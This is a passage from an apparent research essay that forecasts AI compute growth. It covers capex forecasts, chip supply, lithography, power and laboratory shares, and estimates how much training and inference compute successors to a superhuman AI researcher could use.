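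- The investment bank Jefferies puts the analysts' consensus at $1.04 trillion for the four alone, in a note covered by 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).
- The research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion from nine American and Chinese companies, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
- JPMorgan forecasts $1.4 trillion for all AI-related capex, followed by a levelling-off in 2028, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026), an article in the Greek financial press.

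These totals cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar amounts. Multiplying each rate by 1.49 gives the growth in new compute that the money could buy.

| Forecaster | Growth in capex, 2026 to 2027 | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | At least 25% | At least 1.9× |
| Jefferies (consensus) | About 42% | 2.1× |
| TrendForce | 60% | 2.4× |
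| JPMorgan | Nearly 100% | Nearly 3× |

Growth in chip sales would speed up only under JPMorgan's forecast. Under the other three, it could be at or a little below the recent rate of 2.5×, if prices stay favorable.

Each year's chip sales add to the total stock of compute that developers work with. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, three times the total a year earlier. If annual sales grow 2.5× a year after that, the total reaches about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. The stock's growth would slow from 3× in 2025 to 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, and would keep approaching 2.5× for as long as sales grew at that rate.

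### How a laboratory can outgrow the world

A single laboratory can increase its compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the stock. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) when 2023 ended to 0.6 GW twelve months later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e, or growth of around 4× a year.

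Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about one quarter between sale and use. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s.

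For the end of 2025, this method gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the bills by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from the power data and 506,000 from the bills. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5× in 2025 based on the power data and 3.2× based on the bills. The usual figure of 4× lies between them and is only a rough estimate.

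Anthropic's compute probably grew even faster, from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to over a million a year later. The evidence for the later figure is weaker because it relies heavily on an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated Anthropic's capacity.

Epoch AI estimates the laboratories' share of the world's running AI compute. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. On that basis, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the running total, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and those two plus xAI had 20% to 30%. Google and Meta own about a third of all AI compute, but they rent much of it to cloud customers or use it to recommend content and target advertising. Epoch's best guess is that the five leading laboratories, including those inside Google and Meta, used less than half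 of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies that run open-weight models, and to fields such as image generation, biology and robotics.

That leaves the laboratories a good deal of room, and Epoch illustrates how long it might last. Suppose two laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third a year:

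share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

In Epoch's illustration, the two laboratories' share of the world's compute stock reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (Epoch gives about 80%). It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, or in mid-2031 counting from the end of 2025. The result depends strongly on how fast the world's stock grows. If the stock grew 2.5× a year, which is slower than Epoch assumes but in line with recent chip sales, the share would grow 1.6× a year and reach 100% after only 3.4 years, in mid-2029.

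Other companies need compute too, so the laboratories' growth would have to slow towards the growth rate of the world's compute well before they used all of it. The slowdown comes sooner if four or five laboratories are expanding at once. One of them can still expand quickly by taking over a competitor's machines. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's stock of chips.

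If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2028, its near successors would follow by 2030 or 2031, just as the laboratories can no longer grow by taking a larger share.

Beyond that point, a laboratory could keep growing 4× a year only if the world's compute grew 4× a year. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.49, so spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Epoch says more loosely that capex would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At 2.7× a year, capex would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of gross world product, the 2030 figure would be roughly a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch thinks this spending would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even 2.5× annual compute growth would require capex to rise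 1.7× a year, to $4.7 trillion in 2030.

### Whether the money will last

The capital spending of the six large companies that Moody's follows has exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time. Moody's calculates that they generated nearly $650 billion in operating cash flow over twelve months, and it expects them to spend over $800 billion in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five of them spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

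The companies make up the difference by borrowing, selling shares and leasing. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, Moody's found that the five largest had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026. They had a further $2.8 trillion of commitments, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's does not count most of the $2.8 trillion as debt.

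Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Alphabet and Amazon still kept their spending plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Jefferies noted that lenders were demanding a higher premium on corporate bonds, and its strategist Christopher Wood thought the capex race might peak in 2026.

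A peak that early seems unlikely. Companies would have to cancel existing orders, and Moody's sees little risk of cuts in 2027 because companies have already committed a substantial part of the money. Moody's is less sure about 2028 and 2029, when it expects spending to depend on whether AI developers can earn enough from end customers, who will want to see productivity gains. Sean Hwang, a Moody's vice president, told The Korea Times that nobody knows whether those gains will take a year or two, or more than a decade as in earlier computing revolutions.

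### Memory, packaging and lithography

An AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join these parts in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips, however plentiful the other two are.

In 2026 the shortage was in memory. Hwang said that SK hynix and Samsung, the two large Korean suppliers, could not provide as much HBM and ordinary server memory as the big cloud companies wanted, and that those companies would otherwise have invested more. Key4biz reports that customers have already reserved almost all the AI memory due in 2027 and 2028. A laboratory that decides in 2027 to double its purchases for the following year may therefore have to outbid a customer who already has a contract.

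The supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, also limits how many processors chip makers can produce. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780–870 GW of data centres. But chip makers use some of the machines for other products. With half the EUV capacity, they would produce enough AI chips for 390–430 GW.

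Europe 2031 expects about 370 GW of AI data centres in the world by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Chips for the additional 340 GW would take around 40% of what lithography machines could produce. Lithography alone does not rule out faster growth, since AI companies might outbid other chip buyers for more than half the capacity. Packaging and memory could also limit production, and Europe 2031 cites both as reasons why actual output will be much lower than the theoretical maximum.

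### Electricity and buildings

The 340 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts would power about 340 million American homes. More efficient chips need less power for the same computation, as OpenAI's record shows, but total power demand has still grown several-fold in a few years.

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. A connection can take years in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects plan to generate their own power. Moody's expects chip shortages and limited electricity to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build than companies had planned, but it does not expect demand for compute to weaken in 2027.

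Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware after delivery, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Construction therefore takes up most of the lead time, which gives outsiders a chance to spot large sites before they are finished. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. At that pace, the largest known site would grow roughly 2.2× a year, slower than the more than 3× a year between Colossus and Colossus 2. A developer could still exceed 2.2× with a site that isn't yet public, or by spreading a training run over several sites.

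Because of these lead times, much of the compute available on any given date was already under construction or on order two years earlier. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026, plus $152 billion in leases that have not begun and other obligations. Part of this is for energy and inventory, and the spending is spread over several years. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029.

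Suppose a company completes the first superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Construction of most data centres running in mid-2030 would have begun before the system existed, so even if the company became far richer, it might not be able to add much to the world's supply in those two years. Its quickest way to grow would be to take compute from other uses. A laboratory with 15% of the world's stock could double its compute in a few months if cloud companies moved enough of their capacity to it. New construction in response to the breakthrough would matter mainly in the third year.

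A slowdown would take effect with the same delay. If investors lost confidence in 2028, companies would still finish many of the sites they had begun, although they could postpone some and leave others partly empty. Governments or laboratories that wanted to hold back the successors would have to limit how developers used the large amount of new hardware already on its way.

### How long the growth could continue

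The best evidence for continued growth is the laboratories' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI, which considers the first-quarter pace almost certainly unsustainable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI internally expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of that year, power capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025. If efficiency per watt also keeps improving at its recent rate, computing power would grow about 3.3× a year.

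Demand from other customers also looks strong. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter of 2026. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget. But cloud revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because some of it comes from AI developers spending investors' money. Oracle, for example, has $664 billion in contracted future revenue and is building data centres for OpenAI and Meta. If the developers' sales disappoint, some of those contracts may be worth less than their face value.

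Epoch AI says the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. That fits with its May analysis only if the laboratories keep increasing their share of the world's compute until then. In the illustration with 4× and 3× growth, they can barely do so until 2030, but if the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, they reach the limit of that share more than a year too early.

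Europe 2031 expects growth in the world's AI capacity to slow from 3.4× a year historically, and about 2.2× now, to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of limits on lithography. This is a judgement about supply chains, and the forecast's own figures leave more than half of lithography capacity for other products. Its total of 370 GW by 2031 is lower than the 435 GW that the AI Futures Project had projected for 2030, and Europe 2031 says the group's newer work points the same way.

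These rates describe electrical power, so they understate the growth in compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year while its power grew 3×, so compute per watt rose by about a third a year. If that continued, 1.25× growth in power would mean about 1.7× growth in compute. The slow forecast still has power growing twelvefold, from 30 to 370 GW. Combined with five years of efficiency gains of 25% to 33% a year, that would increase compute roughly forty- or fifty-fold.

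Compute would also keep growing for some time if spending stopped rising, as JPMorgan expects in 2028. Suppose chip sales grow 2.5× a year until the end of 2027 and spending then stays flat, while chips continue to improve by 49% a year. The world's stock of compute would grow 1.9× in 2028, 1.7× in 2029 and 1.6× in 2030, or about fivefold over the three years. A laboratory that doubled its share over the same period would have about ten times its initial compute.

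## How much training compute successors could add

A laboratory with ten times as much compute can train a model with ten times as much, provided it gives the model the same share of its chips for the same length of time. The compute of a single training run is a product of several factors:

training compute = world stock × laboratory's share × run's share × utilisation × length of run × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

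The chip stock is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), so the last factor, speed, is that of one H100. The run's share is the fraction of the laboratory's chips used for the run. Estimating how much each factor changes is enough to work out how much compute a successor adds.

For a central projection, take a superhuman AI researcher that some laboratory completes at the end of 2027, and a successor that follows at the end of 2030. The projection makes these assumptions:

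- Chip sales grow 2.5× a year until the end of 2027, which gives a world stock of about 137 million H100e.
- Spending on chips then grows 30% a year, well below the recent 70% and slightly above the minimum that Moody's expects for 2027.
- Each dollar continues to buy 49% more performance every year.
- The laboratory that trains the successor has twice the share of the world's stock that the first system's laboratory had.
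- The run's share, its length and its utilisation stay the same.

Chip sales then grow 1.94× a year after 2027 (1.3 × 1.49), and the world's stock reaches 1.2 billion H100e at the end of 2030, 8.9 times the 2027 figure. Doubling the laboratory's share brings the increase in training compute to about 18×, or 1.25 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to steady growth of 2.6× a year.

The doubled share is a demanding assumption. A laboratory that had 20% of the world's AI compute in 2027 would need 40% in 2030, and at most two laboratories could hold that share at once.

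### The increase at different growth rates

The same calculation is simpler with a single growth rate for training compute. The table shows the increase at four constant rates and at one rate that declines over time.

| Annual growth | Origin of the rate | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Trend in the largest language models | 5× | 25× | 125× | 3,125× |
| 3.4× | Dean's forecast for the leading company's compute | 3.4× | 12× | 39× | 454× |
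| 2.5× | Recent growth in chip sales | 2.5× | 6.3× | 16× | 98× |
| 1.25× | Dean's forecast for growth in chip production after 2027 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× | 3.1× |
| 2.2×, 1.9×, 1.6×, 1.4×, 1.25× | Europe 2031's forecast of slowing supply | 2.2× | 4.2× | 7× | 12× |

After three years, the constant rates add 2.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the slowing path adds 0.8. Europe 2031 gives only the first and last rates on that path, so the three in between are interpolated. At these rates, the world would have about 350 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2031, close to the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts.

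Both low forecasts leave out improvements in the chips themselves. Dean expects limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip production, measured by silicon area, to 1.25× a year. He also expects computing power per unit of area to grow 1.35× a year. Together, these rates give growth of about 1.7× a year, or almost fivefold in three years instead of twofold. Europe 2031's rates are for electrical power. If compute per watt rises 1.3× a year, the slowing path gives about 15× after three years instead of 7×.

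The world may not have enough chips to sustain the 5× rate. If the largest runs stay on that trend from Grok 4 onwards, they will reach about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. A run of that size needs 7.5 million H100e for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, or 5.5% of the world's stock of AI chips at the time. A successor at the end of 2030 would use 125 times as much compute and need 930 million H100e for 100 days. That is 43% of the stock at that point if chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, and 77% in the central projection. If spending stays flat from 2028, it is more than all the AI chips in the world.

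A nine-month run would need only 345 million H100e, but that is still 28% of the world's stock in the central projection. The 5× trend could therefore continue for three years only if one developer controlled a very large share of the world's compute and spent most of a year using it to train a single model.

The central projection needs much less. It ends with a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would occupy 11% of the world's stock for 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast a similar figure. It expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 is the reference. But such a run would probably need several sites. The leading AI supercomputers have grown 2.5× a year, and on that trend Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest one in 2030 could need two million chips and cost about $200 billion. If the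 trend is extended from the original Colossus, the largest supercomputer would reach about 40 million H100e at the end of 2030, less than a third of what the 100-day run would need.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast and its record

Dean published the 3.4× forecast in April 2025 with figures for each year, so we can check it against what has happened since. He built it in three steps.

He began with the world's stock of AI chips, which he expected to grow from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25× a year. Each year, he expected chips to become 1.35× as efficient and the industry to produce 1.65× as much chip area. He got the 1.65× by assuming that suppliers would double their capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory every year, then dividing by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

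Dean used OpenAI as an example of the leading company and expected its share to rise about 1.5× a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplying that annual growth by 2.25 gives 3.4× a year, or a fortyfold increase over the three years.

Finally, he estimated how much of the company's compute would go to training, which gave a schedule of training runs for the scenario's fictional models.

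| Model | Training period | Company's share of world compute | Training's share of company compute | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |

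In *AI 2027*, the company makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 by further training its large model from 2026, which brings total training compute to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The company has a superhuman coder in the first quarter of 2027 and superintelligence in the fourth, but training compute only doubles in between. Most of the gain in ability comes from better algorithms, which the automated researchers find with a growing budget for experiments. Someone who finds the scenario plausible should expect the first successors to arrive before training compute has grown much.

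By late 2026 the hardware forecasts had held up well, and where they were wrong they were mostly too low.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 16 million or fewer running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million, if 2.6× growth holds for the year |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million) |
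| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, largest public estimate) |

The world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Its latest figure, from November 2026, is 2.6× over one year. Both are higher than Dean's 2.25×. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold in two years, slightly faster than Dean's rate. OpenAI's plans also match Dean's forecast that the leading company would have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by then and its chips keep becoming more efficient, it will have about 19 million.

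In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found compute growth mostly on pace with the group's own scenario, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The group's best guess, which it described as extremely uncertain, was that no leading company had conducted a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The scenario's Agent-0, due in May 2025, was already supposed to use five to sixteen times as much compute as GPT-4.5, depending on which of Epoch's two estimates for GPT-4.5 is right. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than twice its higher estimate for GPT-4.5, which conflicts somewhat with AI Futures Project's guess, but Grok 4 is also well below the scenario's schedule.

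A larger run that no outsider could estimate may have taken place in 2026. But the public evidence suggests that the company had about as much hardware as Dean expected and used far less of it than he expected for any single model. He had anticipated that his figures for how a company would use its chips would be the weakest part of his forecast. He called them a best guess, while he described his figures for chip production as informed.

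### Moving compute into a single run

If developers use only a small part of their compute for their largest training run, they can enlarge that run quickly without buying more chips. The size of the increase could vary with how they currently divide their compute.

The best evidence is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put its spending that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024 and added the training spending to get about $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of R&D spending. The largest was GPT-4.5, at about $400 million, which is the middle of the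 range Epoch AI got by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later published similar figures when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

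Suppose a laboratory's largest training run uses 10% of its R&D compute, and the next one uses 50%. This makes the run five times as large, adding 0.7 orders of magnitude. Combined with the central projection of 18× growth over three years, the total increase is about 90×. The laboratory can do this only once, because going from 50% to 100% would only double the run.

Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the FLOP. This larger share doesn't reduce the possible jump in training compute, because a chip moved from an experiment to the final run would presumably be used as fully as the run's other chips.

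Time is a more serious limit. OpenAI had about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024 by Dean's estimate, so GPT-4.5 probably occupied between 16% and 40% of them while it was training. It accounted for such a small part of the year's spending because it trained for only three to five months. To use half of a year's R&D compute on one model, a laboratory would have to put every R&D chip on it for six months, or half of them for the full year. Research would slow or stop in the meantime. The laboratory could instead take chips from inference for its products, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but then it would have to turn away paying customers.

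Dean's figures also suggest less room for a jump. He assumed that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and experiments only 4%. Epoch's estimate for final runs is far lower, at about 7% of all compute spending. Some of the difference may come from how training runs are defined, since a company can spend heavily on runs that never lead to a release. But if the largest runs already took 40%, raising their share to 50% would by itself give them only 25% more compute.

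But he also expected laboratories to shift a growing share of their compute from training to experiments, because a company with many automated researchers has more ideas than it can test. A laboratory with a superhuman AI researcher would be in that position, so it might train its next model on a smaller share of its chips.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, skip much of the experimentation and put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not. The developer most likely to concentrate its compute in one large successor may therefore be a competitor that did not build the first superhuman system. It could do so within months of learning how that system was made.

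### Whether success would bring more hardware

Forecasts based on present spending could be too low if the first superhuman system makes more money available. Such a system could earn large revenues and attract investment in more chips, and it might also help design them. Its larger successors would then earn even more.

Money seems to reach the laboratories quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest laboratories plan projects that cost far more than their profits. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026. But it did so by renting, and according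 to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year by May. Some of the extra money therefore went into higher prices for existing chips.

Chip output can also jump within months when factories are already switching to a better product. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, doubled the computing power it shipped, to two million H100e, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. But companies must plan such a change long in advance, and data centres begun in response to a system completed at the end of 2027 would mostly matter from 2030 onwards.

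In the central projection, doubling chip sales from 2030 onwards would raise the growth in the world's stock from 8.9× to 13× over three years, and from 34× to 64× over five. Even the three-year figure is generous, because chips that arrive in late 2030 come too late for a model that finishes training in December. Sales were already growing 1.94× a year, so doubling them would require chip makers to deliver almost four times as much in 2030 as in 2029. They managed a larger increase in 2023, when AI chips took up a tiny part of the world's chip production. It would be much harder in 2030, when AI chips may take up a large part of that production.

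Better chip designs could add compute without new buildings. Dean expected leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but he thought this would raise the average efficiency of new chips that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%. He reasoned that hardware improvements were becoming harder to find and that the companies would use most of their automated research for other things.

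The AI Futures Project leaves hardware research out of its model and acknowledges that including it would bring superintelligence closer. Earlier forecasts by Davidson and Epoch AI, as the AI Futures Project describes them, did include it. They divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how progress would accelerate as AI took over more of them. Leaving out hardware research probably makes little difference to training compute in the first three years, because manufacturers still have to produce a new design and install it in data centres.

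### Why the arrival date matters

How much hardware successors can use also depends on when the first superhuman system arrives. If supply slows as Europe 2031 forecasts, the world's AI power capacity will grow 1.6×, then 1.4×, then 1.25× in the three years following a system completed at the end of 2027. For a system completed at the end of 2032, capacity will grow 1.25× in each of the next three years if growth stays at the forecast's final rate.

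The leading laboratory could still double its share of the world's compute after 2027, but by 2032 it would probably have no room left to do so.

| Factor over three years | First system at the end of 2027 | First system at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| World power capacity | 2.8× | 2.0× |
| Compute per watt, at 1.3× a year | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Laboratory's share | 2× | 1× |
| Training compute | 12× | 4× |

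The 12× is lower than the central projection's 18× because Europe 2031 forecasts that lithography will limit supply, while the central projection assumes supply keeps up with spending.

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion based on funding. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. Natural text to train on would run out around the same time.

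That condition matters because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might well be the success that sustains funding, so the funding slowdown would not come at the time predicted in the essay. If no such system appears by 2029, compute growth slows, which would further delay the first superhuman system. A late first system therefore tends to be followed by slow compute growth.

A breakthrough in 2032 could still restart the growth, at a speed that would depend on why it had slowed. If investors had lost interest, a superhuman system could bring them back within months, and suppliers might have unused capacity to sell. If lithography machines were the limit, as Europe 2031 predicts, more money would mainly raise prices until manufacturers had built more machines.

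### The range and what moves it

The next table changes one assumption of the central projection at a time, except in the last row, which combines Europe 2031's slower supply with a later date.

| Change to the central projection | Increase in training compute after three years |
|---|---|
| None | 18× |
| Spending on chips stays flat after 2027 | 11× |
| Spending on chips grows about 70% a year | 32× |
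| Laboratory's share of world compute does not rise | 9× |
| Run's share of laboratory compute halves | 9× |
| Run's share of laboratory compute rises fivefold | 90× |
| First system arrives at the end of 2032 and supply slows | 4× |

For a first superhuman system in 2027 or 2028, a reasonable range for the increase in training compute is therefore about 10× to 90×. Combining all the favourable changes gives about 160×, and combining all the unfavourable ones except the later date gives less than 3×, but either result would require several separate changes to occur together.

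The result depends most on the training run's share of the laboratory's compute. It is ten times larger if that share rises fivefold than if it halves, whereas it is three times larger with 70% growth in spending than with flat spending. The assumption about the run's share also has the least evidence behind it, since the public figures cover one leading laboratory in 2024 and two much smaller companies in 2025.

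## Inference compute: more copies and longer thinking

A laboratory can get more out of a trained model without training a new one by running more copies to take on more tasks, running them faster to finish sooner, or letting them reason longer to get better answers. All three use the same chips, so when the supply is fixed, doing more of one leaves fewer chips for the others.

### From a training run to working years

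Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in producing every token. Each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs the same 2N for each token of text, plus about 4N to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND FLOP. If a developer spent the same compute on running the finished model, it would get

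tokens generated = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Model size cancels out of the ratio of training compute to inference compute, because a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same text and ten times as much to run.

If the training data contains 30 trillion tokens (D = 3 × 10¹³), the compute used for training could generate 90 trillion tokens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes in the "From AGI to Superintelligence" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a person would think 12 million tokens in a 2,000-hour working year, so 90 trillion tokens correspond to 7.5 million working years. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips could generate these tokens in the next 100 days, matching the output of about 27 million full-time workers over that period.

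The approximation leaves out several things:

- Chips run less efficiently in inference. Dean assumes they reach 40% of peak speed in training but only 10% when they serve customers, which would reduce the 7.5 million working years to 1.9 million for the same chips and time.
- A model also has to read its instructions and any documents, and very long texts cost extra computation per token.
- Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula still works for them if N counts only the parameters in use.
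- Reinforcement learning adds to the cost of training, and 6ND does not describe it well.
- A token from a model may be worth more or less than a token of human thought.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes a much higher estimate from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Under the 3D rule, even 300 million working years would require 40 times as much training data as in the example.

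The rule also gives a rough estimate of how many copies of a successor a laboratory could run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, cites research finding that developers get the best results by increasing parameters and training data in about equal proportion. If training compute grows 18×, as in the central projection, each would grow about 4.2×. A laboratory with 18 times as much compute could then run 18 times as many copies of the old model as before, but only about four times as many copies if it ran the successor instead.

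### How many copies can run at once

The number of simultaneous copies depends on how fast each one runs:

copies = H100e × 10¹⁵ × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ (2N × tokens per second per copy)

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for inference at 10% utilisation, and the model had 2 trillion parameters (Dean's guess for one of OpenAI's largest models), the chips would generate about 21 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 13 million copies at 100 tokens a minute each, or 425,000 copies thirty times as fast, at 50 tokens a second.

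The model's size is the least certain input. If the model had a tenth of the parameters, the same chips could run 130 million copies at the slower speed. The 1.7 million H100e exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25%.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. That agrees fairly well with the worked example, in which 13 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as 56 million full-time workers.

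### What speed costs

In practice, doubling the speed of each copy would cut the number of copies a laboratory could run by more than half, although the formula implies exactly half. To produce a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory. It can load them once and use them for many copies, which is efficient but slows each copy. Running fewer copies at once makes each one faster, but the chip then produces fewer tokens each time it loads the parameters.

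Dean calculates two extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of the specialised inference chips he expects in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is thirty times as fast in the second case, but total output is about a fifteenth as large.

Aschenbrenner uses a milder rule from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which a laboratory can exchange k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast. This exchange reduces total output by a factor of k. For k = 5, the laboratory gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast.

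Speed is still worth paying for when each step of a task depends on the one before. A thousand copies can search a thousand documents at once, but they cannot start on the tenth step of a proof until one of them has finished the ninth.

### Why published estimates differ

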